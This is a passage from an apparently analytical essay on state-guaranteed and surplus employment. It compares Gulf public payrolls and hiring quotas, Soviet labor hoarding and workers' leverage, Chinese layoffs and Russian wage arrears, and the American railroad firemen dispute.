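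Governments have tried to make private employers hire citizens who lack government jobs. Saudi Arabia has set quotas for hiring citizens since 2011, and in April 2026 it reserved 69 more types of job for Saudis, including secretarial work and translation, according to Semafor's *Gulf countries push nationals to take private sector jobs* (2026). But a firm that can get the same work from a cheaper migrant may add a Saudi to its payroll without giving them real work, and treat the salary as a tax. Hertog found such "phantom employment" across the region in 2014. *Can we Saudize the labor market without damaging the private sector?* describes many of the jobs that the Saudi quotas produced as "unproductive or not even real". In these cases the state has shifted the expense of make-work from its own budget to private firms.

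The outsiders have little bargaining power. They cannot strike against a government that does not employ them, and employers can replace them with migrants. They can still protest, and Dawn's *Putting the Gulf to work* describes a rare demonstration in which around 200 unemployed Saudi graduates gathered outside the education ministry in Riyadh to demand government jobs. Hertog (2025) sees the division between insiders and outsiders as a new way to understand the region's unrest since the late 2000s.

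He also finds that labor organizations representing outsiders have begun to show solidarity with migrants. This makes economic sense because employers would have less reason to prefer migrants to citizens if migrants could change jobs freely and had to receive a decent wage. Kuwait's union federation has called for an end to the sponsorship system. The Daily Tribune's *Study highlights ‘urgent need’ for enhanced migrant worker social protection in Gulf* reports that Bahrain's federation worked on a study that recommended better social protection for migrants. But Ennis notes that demands for youth employment in the richer Gulf states often come with xenophobic complaints.

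Hertog concludes that rentier-state theory has to change because it allowed for little class division or inequality among citizens. Noria Research accepts this new division among citizens but points to an older one between men and women. Women make up 42 percent of public employees in Oman and 56 percent in Bahrain, and many families find government work more acceptable for them than private work. A hiring freeze therefore removes the main way women in these countries have obtained an income from the state.

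### The Iran war and public budgets

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 cut off part of the income that funds these jobs. *From war shock to comeback* (Salman, 2026) reports that the IMF expects the six Gulf economies together to shrink by 4.8 percent in 2026 and grow by 9.1 percent in 2027. In April, the IMF had forecast growth of 2 percent for 2026. IMF staff completed their review of Kuwait a few weeks before the war, so it is out of date on growth and oil exports, but its description of the payroll still holds.

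Qatar had to stop producing liquefied natural gas, its main export, after Iranian strikes damaged its facilities and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz became difficult. It cut the budgets of state entities by as much as 30 percent and foreign aid by about 85 percent, according to *Qatar Implements Sweeping Spending Cuts Amid Regional Conflict* (Lion 2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting. The UAE instead sped up public projects to support its economy, according to MEED's *UAE steps up project spending as war bites* (2026).

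The war's effect on public hiring is harder to determine. A state entity whose budget is cut might hire fewer people, delay construction or cancel contracts. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund controls around half a trillion dollars, enough to pay civil servants through a long interruption in gas sales. Large savings protect employees from a sudden loss of income. They also help a government withstand strikes by its employees, as Kuwait's stored oil did in 2016.

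### Parliament and citizenship in Kuwait

Kuwaitis used to have more political voice than other Gulf citizens. Under the 1962 constitution they elected a National Assembly that could question ministers, vote them out and block laws. The emir chose the prime minister, and there were no legal political parties, but governments could not ignore the Assembly. For years its members refused to let the government borrow, partly because they did not trust it with the money.

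In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved the Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but public employees kept their salaries. No longer needing the Assembly's approval, the government enacted a law in March 2025 that allowed it to issue debt for the first time since 2017. In January 2026 the Civil Service Council approved amendments linking performance to allowances, which make up as much as 70 percent of some salaries. With an elected Assembly, employees would have had representatives to lobby against these changes, though the Assembly might still have accepted them.

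The comparison with Qatar and the UAE also suggests that citizens' income from the state does not depend on their political voice. Both countries gave citizens large raises in 2011, though neither had a parliament as powerful as Kuwait's. When Kuwaitis lost their Assembly, they did not immediately lose their generous government payroll.

Some lost their citizenship as well. A decree of December 2024 put at risk women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage after 1987. More than 32,000 had their status reviewed, and 2,500 lost their citizenship in January 2025 alone, according to Noria Research. (It credits the decree to the National Assembly, which the emir had dissolved seven months earlier.)

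Noria Research interprets the policy as a way to make oil income last longer by reducing the number of people with a claim on it. This can explain only part of the policy, because Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens, and even if all 32,000 women lost their status, the number of claimants would fall by only about 2 percent. The government says its wider campaign targets fraud and illegal dual nationality.

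Kuwaiti officials reportedly promised that women who lost citizenship acquired by marriage would keep their state salaries and pensions. That would protect their income despite the loss of their political rights. But if the government breaks the promise, they will have no vote to use against it, and Kuwait currently has no parliament they could appeal to.

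## Guaranteed employment in the Soviet Union

Most Soviet workers, unlike idle clerks in a Gulf ministry, made things that somebody wanted. Their factories employed more people than they needed, yet managers complained of labor shortages. The government stopped paying unemployment benefits in October 1930 and did not bring them back until 1990, because officially nobody was unemployed. Several economists who studied the system think full employment was largely an accident, although the government presented it as one of socialism's great achievements.

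### How labor was both surplus and scarce

The Hungarian economist János Kornai traced full employment to the way planners treated factories. Ministries gave managers output targets and judged them by the results. A factory that lost money seldom had to close, because the state would cover the loss with a subsidy, an easy loan or a tax concession. Kornai called a firm's justified expectation of such help a soft budget constraint. A Soviet manager therefore had much less reason than a private employer at risk of bankruptcy to ask whether an extra worker was worth the wage.

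Managers also wanted extra workers because parts and materials often arrived late or in the wrong size. A factory might stand half idle for weeks and then produce most of its monthly target in a few days, a practice known as storming. Filtzer (2010), in *Labor discipline and the decline of the Soviet system*, explains that managers kept a permanent surplus of workers for these rushes.

Soviet managers kept reserve workers because supplies were unreliable, which produced a surplus and a shortage of labor at once. Suppose a town has 10,000 workers, and its factories could meet their targets with 9,000 if supplies came on time. If every manager wants a reserve of 25 percent, together they try to employ 11,250 people. The town then has 1,000 more workers than efficient production needs, but its managers are 1,250 short. In Poland, which had a similar system, there were at one point more than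 90 vacancies for each jobseeker, according to Nintil's *The Soviet Union*, an essay that draws mainly on books by Kornai and the economist J. L. Porket.

The labor shortage also sustained itself. Managers could not push workers who could easily find another job, so people worked slowly and carelessly. Their factories delivered defective parts late to other factories, whose managers responded by hoarding more labor.

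On this account, nobody needed to plan full employment. McAuley (1997), in *Social Policy and the Labor Market in Russia During Transition*, also attributes full employment to excess demand for goods rather than to any specific employment policy. The economist Philip Hanson called it "serendipitous".

Granick (1979), in *Labor Markets in the USSR*, gives Soviet leaders more credit. He points out that planners limited the total each enterprise could spend on pay, known as its wage fund, and enforced the limit fairly well. Enterprises could run losses much more easily than they could overspend on wages, so a manager who hired unneeded people had less money for everyone else's bonuses. In 1973, employers also did not hire about 26 percent of the jobseekers whom labor offices sent to fill their reported vacancies.

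Granick argues that Soviet leaders valued secure jobs and accepted low productivity in exchange. Workers who raised output through extra effort lost most of the extra pay the following year, but planners expected the effort to continue. Workers therefore preferred an easy pace. When one factory stopped hiring, others nearby could take on more people and let everybody work a little less.

Granick's main evidence is an experiment that began in 1967 at the Shchekino chemical works. The government guaranteed a small number of enterprises a fixed wage fund for three to five years, however many people they employed, so they could shed workers and share out the savings. Officials praised the scheme for years but never extended it widely. Granick suspects that they feared the unemployment it would cause. That is plausible, but workers elsewhere also had little reason to want the same arrangement,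 because average pay at the showcase plant grew only 2.3 percentage points a year faster than in industry as a whole over the first four years.

Kornai and Granick may be describing different stages of the same history. Kornai thought that full employment began as a by-product of rapid growth, but that workers came to regard it as an acquired right, which the leadership could not then take away.

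The Soviet case is therefore only partly make-work. A manager who needed extra fitters for the last week of the month had a use for them, even if they were idle in the first. The state, which ultimately paid their wages, would have done better with reliable deliveries and fewer fitters. Most of these jobs existed because managers hoarded labor, and rarely because they wanted to keep people occupied or loyal.

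Hiring quotas for young people came closer to make-work because, as with the Saudi quotas for hiring citizens, employers had to find something for the recruits to do. Managers avoided hiring workers aged 15 to 17 because the law required a full day's pay for their shorter hours. In 1966 a change in the school system produced 2.6 million secondary graduates at once, but higher education had fewer than half a million full-time places. *The National Politics of Labor Policy* (Grossman, 1977) describes how the government ordered enterprises to fill between 0.5 and 10 percent of their payroll with young people.

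### A right that was also a duty

The 1977 constitution guaranteed citizens a job and let them choose their occupation, though the choice had to take society's needs into account. It also made conscientious work a duty and declared that avoiding socially useful work was incompatible with the principles of a socialist society.

Most Soviet republics adopted laws against "parasitism" between 1957 and 1961. According to Nintil, a person could be punished for going more than four months without a socially useful job. Granick describes the most severe penalty as banishment to areas with work camps. In 1964 a Leningrad court sentenced the poet Joseph Brodsky under such a law to five years of exile and labor in the far north. Workers who took more than three weeks between jobs also lost their record of uninterrupted service, which affected their social security benefits.

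Soviet citizens could therefore leave a job, but they had to take another. They had gained the freedom to leave only in April 1956, when the government repealed a 1940 law that made quitting without permission a crime. Graduates of universities and technical colleges still had to spend three years in a post that the authorities assigned to them.

Employers found it very hard to dismiss anyone. An enterprise that no longer needed a worker remained responsible for finding that person another job. The economist E. Manevich proposed in 1965, and again in 1969, that special agencies should find these workers jobs and that the state should support them while they looked. The government did not adopt the idea, presumably because it would have meant admitting that socialism had unemployment. The law guaranteed work but not the worker's existing job (Mandel 1989, *Perestroika and the Working Class*).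 Workers had nevertheless come to see their present jobs as theirs by right.

Soviet managers rarely fired workers for breaking the rules. Alex Pravda's *Spontaneous Workers' Activity in the Soviet Union* (1977) cites surveys from the late 1960s which found that 7 to 10 percent of the workforce committed disciplinary offenses in a year. Common offenses included absenteeism and turning up drunk. Most offenders got a reprimand, and some boasted that nobody would ever sack them.

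### How many workers were surplus

Estimates of overstaffing vary, partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate measures | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus workers as a share of the workforce | 10–15% | Porket, cited by Nintil |
| Staff whom many factory directors would dismiss if they could share out the wages | 25–33% | A Soviet journalist, cited by Mandel |
| Share of a shift that the average industrial worker spent idle, Khrushchev years | 13–14% | Filtzer |
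| The same, late 1980s | 10–20% | Filtzer |
| Workers who chose to change jobs each year | 19–22% | Pravda |

The directors' figure is the highest, but it describes what they would do if they could keep the savings, and it may include some bravado. Idle time is also a poor measure of surplus labor, because a lathe operator waiting for a missing part may be essential once it arrives. At Moscow's AZLK car factory, the assembly lines stopped for long periods almost every day, once for lack of gearboxes and another time for lack of grease. For industry alone, the economist Vladimir Gimpelson later reported overstaffing of 15 to 25 percent. That range is well below the roughly 40 percent of public posts in southern Italy that Alesina and colleagues judged surplus.

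Soviet workers could and did change jobs. Granick puts the quit rate in industry at about 19 percent a year, and total departures at about 30 percent. Pravda considered voluntary turnover similar to Britain's, and found that people usually spent three or four weeks between jobs.

Despite the guarantee, some married women in coal and steel towns wanted work but found few jobs open to them. They did not appear in official figures because nobody could register as unemployed.

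### What workers could get by themselves

Unlike people in pure make-work jobs, Soviet workers could put pressure on an employer by threatening to quit, since a manager who lost a fitter might not find another before the next rush. Spare staff would normally have weakened this threat, but because every employer hoarded them, workers were harder to replace.

Workers used this power in ways that seldom looked like protest. Filtzer describes people wandering around the shop floor, leaving early for lunch and going home before the end of the shift. Some of this was unavoidable, because a worker who kept to the timetable might find no food left in the canteen or miss the last bus. Skilled machinists could refuse to make a badly paid part until they had finished better-paid jobs.

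Managers also protected workers' pay. When planners raised output norms, the quotas on which piece rates depended, managers might ignore the change, record work that nobody had done or award bonuses for ordinary duties. When the machine-building industry did apply a strict wage reform under Khrushchev, so many machine-tool operators left the trade that dangerous bottlenecks developed. Under Gorbachev, a new agency inspected the quality of factory output so rigidly that workers lost substantial bonuses, and the resulting discontent led the government to abandon the policy.

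In these cases, workers defeated national policy without organizing. Thousands decided separately to quit, without a union to coordinate them or leaders for the state to arrest. But people who act separately can get only what individual managers are able to give. A foreman could overlook a long lunch or falsify a time sheet, but he could not put more meat in the shops, improve the design of Soviet machinery or allow a free election.

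The bargaining was also unequal. Filtzer describes an exchange of favors in which managers could offer or withhold benefits such as housing, scarce food and places at rest homes. Unskilled workers had less to bargain with than skilled ones. Women were concentrated in jobs with low pay and bad conditions. Many relied on supplements for hazardous work, so some resisted safety improvements that would have ended those payments. Mandel points out that many of the favors managers granted were illegal, which made it harder for workers who accepted them to confront management openly.

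### Novocherkassk and the limits of protest

Workers had no independent unions to bargain for them. The official unions distributed pensions and sickness benefits but did not negotiate wages, and elections offered a single approved candidate. Citizens could write letters of complaint, which the authorities took seriously. *The Dynamic Side of the Leonid Brezhnev Era* (Rutland, 2011) reports the political scientist Martin Dimitrov's finding that officials trusted these letters more than opinion polls as a guide to the public mood. However, letter writers could not penalize officials who ignored their complaints.

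Open protest was dangerous. On June 1, 1962, the government sharply raised the prices of meat and butter. Managers at the electric locomotive works in Novocherkassk, in southern Russia, had also recently cut piece rates, and the workers walked out. The next day thousands of people marched to the city center, where soldiers opened fire and killed about two dozen of them. Courts later sentenced seven people to death for their part in the unrest. Soviet newspapers did not report the killings.

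The strikers' work was useful, since the country needed locomotives, but this did not protect them. The government could absorb the loss from a strike at one plant. It worried much more about a protest that might spread to other cities, and in 1962 it was willing to use force to prevent that.

### Whether workers accepted a bargain

After Novocherkassk, the government left the state price of meat unchanged for almost thirty years, although this required growing subsidies. Western scholars later described this kind of restraint as part of a "social contract". In the version that political scientists such as Peter Hauslohner and Linda Cook examined, the state provided secure jobs, stable prices, fairly equal wages and social services, while workers stayed out of politics. *The Little Deal*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes a related idea, the economist James Millar's "Little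 Deal", which also includes official tolerance of small-scale private dealing.

One objection is that workers never agreed to a contract and could not reject its terms or replace the government if it broke them. Cook herself conceded, according to Rutland, that the phrase "social contract" is misleading because Soviet citizens had no choice. Repression could also explain the lack of unrest without any bargain. Filtzer argues that Stalin's government destroyed workers' ability to act as a class, partly through violence and partly through piece rates that set them against each other. By the 1970s the KGB usually warned students before arresting them. Such mild methods do not show that people were content, since they may have been enough only because harsher methods had already broken up organized opposition.

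If Kornai is right, labor shortages would have kept nearly everyone in work even if Soviet leaders had not cared about workers' loyalty. Job security alone is therefore weak evidence for the thesis that the leaders offered it in exchange for loyalty.

Food prices are better evidence, because no shortage forced the government to keep them low, and holding them down made the queues longer. In the late 1980s the government prepared a reform of retail prices in unusual secrecy. Mandel attributes the secrecy to fear of the unrest that price increases had caused in Eastern Europe, especially in Poland. Cook and Dimitrov (2017), in *The social contract revisited*, use newly available Soviet archives to argue that communist leaders deliberately catered to people's material needs to stay in power. This supports a modest version of the thesis, in which leaders made concessions because they feared workers,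 but it does not establish that workers kept quiet in return.

Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms offer the best evidence of how far the government would go to preserve jobs. Officials expected at least 16 million people to lose their posts over twelve years. A January 1988 resolution promised two months' notice, and two or perhaps three months' pay for those who could not find other work in the same enterprise. The economist Nikolai Shmelev wanted to go further by tolerating some unemployment, which he thought would help curb laziness and drunkenness. Gorbachev praised Shmelev's economic analysis but distanced himself from this proposal, and repeatedly said that existing vacancies could absorb anyone who lost a job.

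For a few months in the autumn of 1988, the government enforced tighter financial rules, and scores of enterprises came close to collapse, but mass layoffs did not follow. Early cuts fell mainly on specialists and office staff. Most of the industrial workers whom managers listed as redundant moved to other jobs in the same enterprise, and many did not know they had been listed.

Advocates of the social contract thesis can cite this caution as evidence that the leaders felt bound by an old promise. Filtzer offers a less political explanation. New private cooperatives lured workers away with better pay, so factories again ran short of labor. Enterprises that had to cover more of their own costs found it easier to cut output and raise prices than to invest in labor-saving machines. The leaders' hesitation probably mattered in 1988, but by 1990 industry was so desperately short of workers that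 most factories would have had little use for permission to dismiss them.

Workers' reactions suggest that they valued job security but did not consider it a fair exchange for political rights. In one of many letters to newspapers about the planned redundancies, a worker wrote that it was no longer in his interest to work well, because greater effort would reveal that some of his colleagues were superfluous. Mandel concludes that workers would have accepted the loss of guaranteed jobs only if they had gained the power to decide when redundancies were justified and how to carry them out. His evidence comes from letters and press reports, so it cannot show how many workers felt this way.

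### The miners' strikes of 1989

On July 10, 1989, coal miners in the Siberian town of Mezhdurechensk went on strike. They wanted more goods in the shops, including soap and sausage, and more control over their mines. The Nation's *Gdansk in Siberia?* reported that the strike spread to fifteen towns and paralyzed the Kuznetsk Basin, or Kuzbass. The strikers added political demands, such as an end to officials' privileges, and asked to speak to the prime minister.

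The coal minister signed an agreement within four days. It gave the miners more control over the mines and pay increases worth $80 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Miners End Strike With Unprecedented Gains* (1989). The article described this as the first time the Soviet government was known to have given in to strikers. The committee that announced the end of the strike represented about 50,000 people.

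But other miners were still joining. State media reported the strike promptly, and news that the first strikers had won concessions probably encouraged the rest. Stoppages spread to Kazakhstan, the Arctic mines at Vorkuta and the Donbass coalfield in Ukraine. Friedgut and Siegelbaum's *Perestroika from Below*, in New Left Review, puts the number of strikers at about 400,000, in an industry that employed over a million people.

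Miners had serious grievances about safety as well as pay and supplies. The Spectator (1989) described 35 demands and quoted an official whose inspectors found three million safety violations each year. Most strikers went back after about two weeks, once the government promised better pay and living conditions. In *The Soviet Working Class Enters the Stage*, Weissman (1989) writes that Gorbachev quickly accepted all the strikers' demands instead of sending troops.

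Part of the reason was certainly that steelworks and power stations depended on coal. NZPA-Reuter's *Miners return but ethnic troubles loom* put the cost of the strike at hundreds of millions of rubles. Miners also had an advantage over workers bargaining alone with a foreman, because whole coalfields stopped together. The country needed its miners as a group, and the government could not simply replace a few of them.

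Although the country had depended on coal for decades, the miners did not win until 1989, when the government was less likely to answer a strike with force. Gorbachev had staked his reputation on openness and reform, and shooting miners would have wrecked it. The surrounding towns also supported the strikers, which would have made an attack harder to contain than the one at Novocherkassk. Even so, the strikers worried about provoking repression and refused help from outsiders.

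The strikes do not settle the argument over the social contract, because two changes came at the same time and either could explain them. Shops were emptier than before, and under the social contract thesis, workers would protest when the government failed to deliver what it had supposedly promised. But people also had less reason to fear soldiers.

Textile workers had much less leverage than miners. In 1990 and 1991, when factories ran out of raw materials, managers put several hundred thousand women in textiles and other light industries on reduced hours or temporary unpaid leave. The women were still formally employed, but a strike would have done their employers little harm while the factories had no materials to work with.

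The miners' strike committees stayed active after the first strike, and miners formed an independent union. In 1991 they struck again, this time with support from allies of Boris Yeltsin, Gorbachev's rival. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Miners' Strike of 1991* describes their demands for Gorbachev's resignation and the transfer of the mines to the republics' governments. The miners could not halt the coal industry's decline, and after the Soviet Union broke up, many kept their jobs but went months without wages.

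## Mass layoffs in China and unpaid wages in Russia

When socialist job security ended, Chinese state firms laid off about 30 million people. Russian firms mostly kept their workers, far more than they had work for, but paid them late, in goods or not at all. Workers in both countries protested, and they mostly won money they were already owed.

### How China broke the iron rice bowl

Before China's market reforms began in 1978, a city worker at a state firm could expect to keep the job for life. The job came with a pension, free health care and usually housing. Chinese people called this the "iron rice bowl". Officials assigned workers to firms, which ended up with far more staff than they needed.

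For years the government protected these workers and changed the terms for newcomers, much as Gulf governments have done. *Labour Market Insecurities in China* (Gu, 2003) explains that recruits had to accept fixed-term contracts from the mid-1980s, while the jobs of people hired earlier remained largely secure until the mid-1990s. The northeast was an exception, because its heavy industry could not make the consumer goods in demand in the new markets. By the end of the 1980s, firms there had sent home perhaps millions of workers. *Xiagang* (Hurst) describes how officials kept this out of the statistics because calling anyone unemployed was so politically sensitive.

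The leadership made layoffs open policy in September 1997. At the Communist Party's Fifteenth Congress, General Secretary Jiang Zemin called for "cutting workers to increase efficiency" and for keeping large state firms while letting go of small ones. Government departments had already set job-cut targets for whole industries, including one million in mining, 1.2 million in textiles and two million in engineering.

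Hurst argues that in much of China, officials gave firms quotas for the percentage of staff to lay off, rather than hardening the soft budget constraint and leaving managers to dismiss the people they did not need. Some firms had to dismiss workers they needed in order to meet the quotas, so being useful to a firm did little to protect a worker's job. Much of the new unemployment appeared in fairly prosperous cities such as Shanghai and Nanjing.

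The state also came to depend less on its industrial workers as a group, since a strike at a state cotton mill matters less when shops can buy cloth elsewhere. According to China Labour Bulletin, a labor rights organization, the number of private firms tripled between 1996 and 2001, and the public sector's share of industrial output fell from 73 percent in 1983 to 11 percent in 2003. Part of that fall came from selling state firms, whose output then counted as private.

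### Laid off but still on the books

Most laid-off workers became *xiagang*, or "off-post". They stopped working but stayed formally attached to the firm, which was supposed to pay them a monthly living allowance for three years. Gu found that most refused to register as unemployed because they feared losing their pensions and other benefits. The official urban unemployment rate was therefore only 2.7 percent in 1997, but including these workers raises it to 8.9 percent.

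Nobody has an exact count of the layoffs. China Labour Bulletin and Rights & Democracy's *No Way Out* (2008) gives 30 million for 1998 to 2004. Hurst thinks the total had already reached 30 million by the end of 1998, but many of those people had lost their work years earlier and were only then counted. Gu's figure of 8.8 million for the end of 1998 seems to include only people who were off-post at that moment. Whichever total is right, more than 60 percent of state-sector jobs eventually disappeared.

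Firms often failed to pay what they had promised. China Labour Bulletin and Rights & Democracy describe several disputes in detail:

| Workplace | What workers expected | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Liaoyang Ferro-Alloy Factory | Back wages, health and heating subsidies, severance pay | An offer of about 600 yuan per year of service, with the promised back wages unpaid |
| Tieshu Textile Factory, Suizhou | A monthly allowance of 127 yuan and the value of shares that managers had pressed them to buy | No allowance, and 27 percent of the shares' original value |
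| Unit 804, a cotton warehouse | Severance papers and pensions | Neither, which also left them unable to claim unemployment benefits |
| Tianyuan Holdings, Yibin | A one-time payment for accepting early retirement | No such payment for more than 1,000 workers |

These cases were probably worse than average, because they led to arrests or harassment and China Labour Bulletin supported the workers involved. But the official trade union federation also admitted that the problem was widespread. In 2007 its vice-chairman said a quarter of laid-off workers at firms that had finished restructuring received no social security benefits.

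### What protest won in China

Independent unions were illegal, so the main accepted channel for complaints was the petition system. More than 1,000 workers at Tianyuan, a chemical plant, took their case to the central government's petitions office in Beijing. The office sent it back to the province, the province sent it to the city, and after 20 months it reached the company the workers were complaining about. China Labour Bulletin and Rights & Democracy cite surveys in which only two or three petitions in a thousand led to any resolution.

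For the 3,000 employees of the Liaoyang factory, street protest worked better than four years of petitions about unpaid wages and corrupt managers. In March 2002 they marched with workers from as many as twenty other factories, and tens of thousands of people filled the streets for more than a week. They demanded their unpaid wages and the removal of a former mayor. Lee's *The Liaoyang Strike and the Unmaking of Mao's Working Class* reports that officials then quickly offered workers most of the money. Investigators came from Beijing, and some of the officials involved lost their posts or went to jail. Courts also sentenced two of the workers' leaders to four and seven years in prison.

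The Liaoyang workers had no production to stop because their factory was bankrupt. Their leverage was their power to cause disruption, which won them payments and the punishment of some officials but did not get the factory reopened. Lee sees the same pattern in the government's behavior more generally, with officials giving way on urgent claims for money but crushing anything that resembled organized political opposition.

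Most protests were smaller than the one in Liaoyang. Workers usually organized factory by factory, a pattern Lee calls "cellular activism". They did so partly because of repression and partly because their claims differed. In Liaoyang, laid-off workers wanted a monthly allowance of 180 yuan, retirees wanted a pension supplement, and veterans objected to unequal pensions. Since firms and local governments were responsible for paying, a worker at one plant had little to gain from pressing the managers of another. Many workers had also bought their apartments from their firms at below the market price, which gave them some security and perhaps something to lose by protesting.

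The political scientist Feng Chen argues in *Subsistence crises, managerial corruption and labour protests in China* (2000) that people protested mainly when they had little or no income. Workers tended to put up with corrupt managers as long as the corruption did not seriously affect their own lives. If so, a small allowance might be enough to calm a protest, and it would cost governments far less than keeping idle workers on full pay.

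Some workers tried to stop the restructuring itself. Chen (2003), in *Industrial restructuring and workers' resistance in China*, found that these protesters in Shanghai and Luoyang appealed mainly to the rights they had held under the old system. In a later study of a city in central China, *Privatization and its discontents in Chinese factories* (2006), Chen judged that appeals to socialist principles were unlikely to bring workers significant gains, because the move to a market economy was irreversible. The appeals were still sensible in one respect, since a Communist government could hardly call socialist slogans subversive.

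### Why Russian firms kept workers they did not pay

Russia abandoned the employment guarantee too, and its output fell much further than China's, yet firms were slow to make mass layoffs. *Why labour hoarding may be rational* (Namazie, 2003) explains why firms across the former Soviet Union behaved this way, although its data come from Kyrgyzstan. Managers did not know whether demand would recover, and skilled workers would be expensive to replace. Firms with more employees also received more state support for their social services. After privatization, employees often owned much of the firm, so managers were reluctant to act against them.

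Above all, firms made surplus workers very cheap to keep. They cut hours, put people on unpaid leave, paid them in goods the firm could not sell, or paid them late. If prices rose by a hypothetical 10 percent a month, a wage paid six months late would buy only 56 percent of what it would have bought on time. In the terms used earlier, Chinese officials ended the subsidy *w* − *v* by removing the job, while Russian managers reduced it by cutting *w*.

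Workers had reasons to stay. Many firms still ran kindergartens, clinics and subsidized canteens, and some provided housing. In 1993 Russian firms spent the equivalent of about 14 percent of their wage bill on such benefits. Changing employers was also less attractive because the new one would probably pay late too, and short hours left time to earn money elsewhere. China's off-post workers likewise kept their ties to their firms mainly for the benefits.

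By late 1998, employers owed back wages to more than half of Russian workers, typically several months' worth. Teachers staged most of the strikes in the second half of the 1990s, and doctors and miners also struck. In May 1998, coal miners blocked railways, including the Trans-Siberian line, until the government sent ministers to negotiate and promised money. In 1989, the miners had relied mainly on stopping the supply of coal. By 1998, many mines were losing money and the miners were already working without pay, so blocking trains was a stronger threat than withholding coal.

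### Governors and their unpaid teachers

Factories had private reasons to hoard labor, but Russian regional governments also employed more teachers, doctors and officials than they could pay. Gimpelson and Treisman (2002) propose in *Fiscal Games and Public Employment* that some governors did this deliberately, using the anger of unpaid workers to extract money from the central government.

Suppose a governor has enough money to pay 100,000 public employees and hires 110,000. By the end of the year, each is owed a little over a month's wages. The teachers strike, and voters blame the president in Moscow at least as much as the governor. The central government could refuse to help, but then the strikes may spread. If it sends the missing money, the governor has 10,000 extra employees at federal expense and a good reason to do the same next year. A central government with strong courts might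 punish a governor for spending money the region did not have. Gimpelson and Treisman expect this kind of overhiring to win federal money where the legal system is weak.

An earlier version of their study aptly described the workers as "hostages". The teachers have leverage because a strike puts pressure on Moscow, but the governor decides what to ask for and receives the money. The most the teachers can expect is the pay they have already earned, and a governor who always paid them on time would lose the best argument for a larger transfer.

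Gimpelson and Treisman support the theory with evidence from Russia's regions, where public employment grew in the 1990s although money was short. But this could also have happened without a plan to obtain federal money. A governor might hire people because local factories had stopped paying them, overestimate the next year's taxes, and then ask Moscow for help. He would end up with too many employees, unpaid wages and a federal transfer, just like a governor who had planned it. The theory can still hold if some governors did not plan it, however. Once Moscow had rescued a few regions, governors elsewhere could see that careful budgeting brought them no advantage.

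### What workers kept

In China, everyone could trace the layoffs to a decision by Party leaders, which local officials and managers carried out. In Russia, nobody announced a policy of withholding wages. A worker owed three months' wages could blame the manager, the customers who had not paid the firm, the governor or the president, and each of them could blame another. This probably made a national protest harder to organize, and it also gave governors their opportunity.

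Russian workers kept more of their old status than laid-off Chinese workers did, since they still had a workplace and a job title. Chinese workers who had belonged to a labor elite often ended up in temporary or casual work. Xu's *Unemployment Policies and Neo-liberalism in China* cites a union survey in which 80 to 90 percent of laid-off workers who had found new jobs by the end of 1999 were in the informal sector. Those who refused such jobs faced public criticism for being lazy and too picky. In Shenyang, the largest city in the northeast, the government offered to buy out workers' remaining claims for 470 yuan per year of service. Lee found that many workers rejected the idea that their years of service could be bought.

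Russian workers could also use their votes to press for their wages. Boris Yeltsin promised to clear the arrears when he ran for re-election as president in 1996, and the government paid some of them before the vote. After he won, the arrears grew again, and the election had given unpaid workers no way to hold him to his promise. Chinese workers had no such vote, but those in Liaoyang got most of their money soon after they began protesting in the streets.

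### How much the fear of unrest was worth

The Chinese record can be read more favorably to the workers. The government waited almost twenty years before it openly attacked the iron rice bowl, and then spread the layoffs over several more. It kept people attached to their firms, ordered allowances for them, and held a national conference on their livelihoods in May 1998. *Xiagang and the Geometry of Urban Political Patronage in China* (Solinger, 2007) describes a period of unease about laid-off workers among the Party elite. The leaders had reason to worry, since by Lee's figures 1.66 million laid-off, retired and active workers took part in protests in 2003. Human Rights Watch's *Protest in the Northeast* calls March 2002 a turning point because it was the first time so many well-organized laid-off workers had protested at once and kept going for weeks.

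Fear of unrest almost certainly made the layoffs slower and more expensive, but it did not prevent them. State firms still cut between seven and nine million jobs in each year from 1998 to 2000. The government also had reasons to delay besides fear, because until private firms had grown, nobody else could employ these workers or replace what they produced.

The workers' most lasting gain was probably social support that no longer depended on having a state job. Lee argues that the protests pushed the government to improve social policy, and over the following decade it expanded health insurance, pensions and a minimum income payment known as *dibao*. These benefits were less generous than the old ones but reached more people. Workers who had kept their state jobs did much better. Hurst describes how the government responded to the 2008 financial crisis by directing large amounts of credit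 and investment to state firms, where wages rose and layoffs almost stopped.

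## Unneeded jobs kept by union contract and by law

Some American unions had more bargaining power than the laid-off workers of Liaoyang, who had no production left to stop. Machines had displaced part of the union members' work, but the rest still kept trains, ships or printing presses running. The unions could make employers accept featherbedding (keeping unneeded workers) by threatening to strike.

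An example with invented numbers shows why an employer might agree to keep unneeded workers and later regret it. Suppose a strike would cost a railroad 2 million, and the union demands that the railroad keep 20 unneeded workers at 10,000 each a year. That comes to 1 million over a five-year contract, so agreeing is cheaper than a strike. But if new machines spread until the same rule covers 2,000 workers, it costs 100 million over five years, and the railroad would do better to face the strike.

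### The diesel firemen

On a steam locomotive, the fireman shoveled coal and tended the fire. A diesel has no fire, so when the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad bought its first diesels, it hired only an engineer for each. Time reported that the railroad replaced the second man with a "dead man's control", which stops the train if the engineer lets go of the throttle.

In February 1937, the firemen's union won most of its demand for a fireman on every type of locomotive. The National Diesel Agreement exempted little more than light yard engines and electric commuter trains. The large railroads then ran 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, according to Emergency Board No. 208's *Report to the President* (1985), and six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels. The agreement cost them almost nothing in 1937, whereas a strike by firemen would have stopped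 the steam engines that pulled nearly every train. By 1960 diesels had replaced steam, and the agreement covered tens of thousands of jobs.

(An emergency board is a panel that the president can appoint when a rail dispute threatens essential transport. Nobody has to follow its recommendations, but the two sides must wait until 30 days after its report before they strike or impose new rules.)

The railroads tried to end the rule in 1956 and again in 1959, when they also began a publicity campaign against featherbedding of all kinds, which they said cost them $500 million a year. Both sides agreed to let a presidential commission study the dispute. Its 15 members, five each from the railroads, the unions and the public, reported in February 1962 after more than 13 months of work. The commission concluded that freight and yard diesels did not need firemen, but that passenger trains should keep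 them. It recommended that the railroads stop hiring firemen for freight and yard work, keep those with at least ten years' service, and compensate the others when dismissing them. A man with five years' service would receive 60 percent of his old pay for three years.

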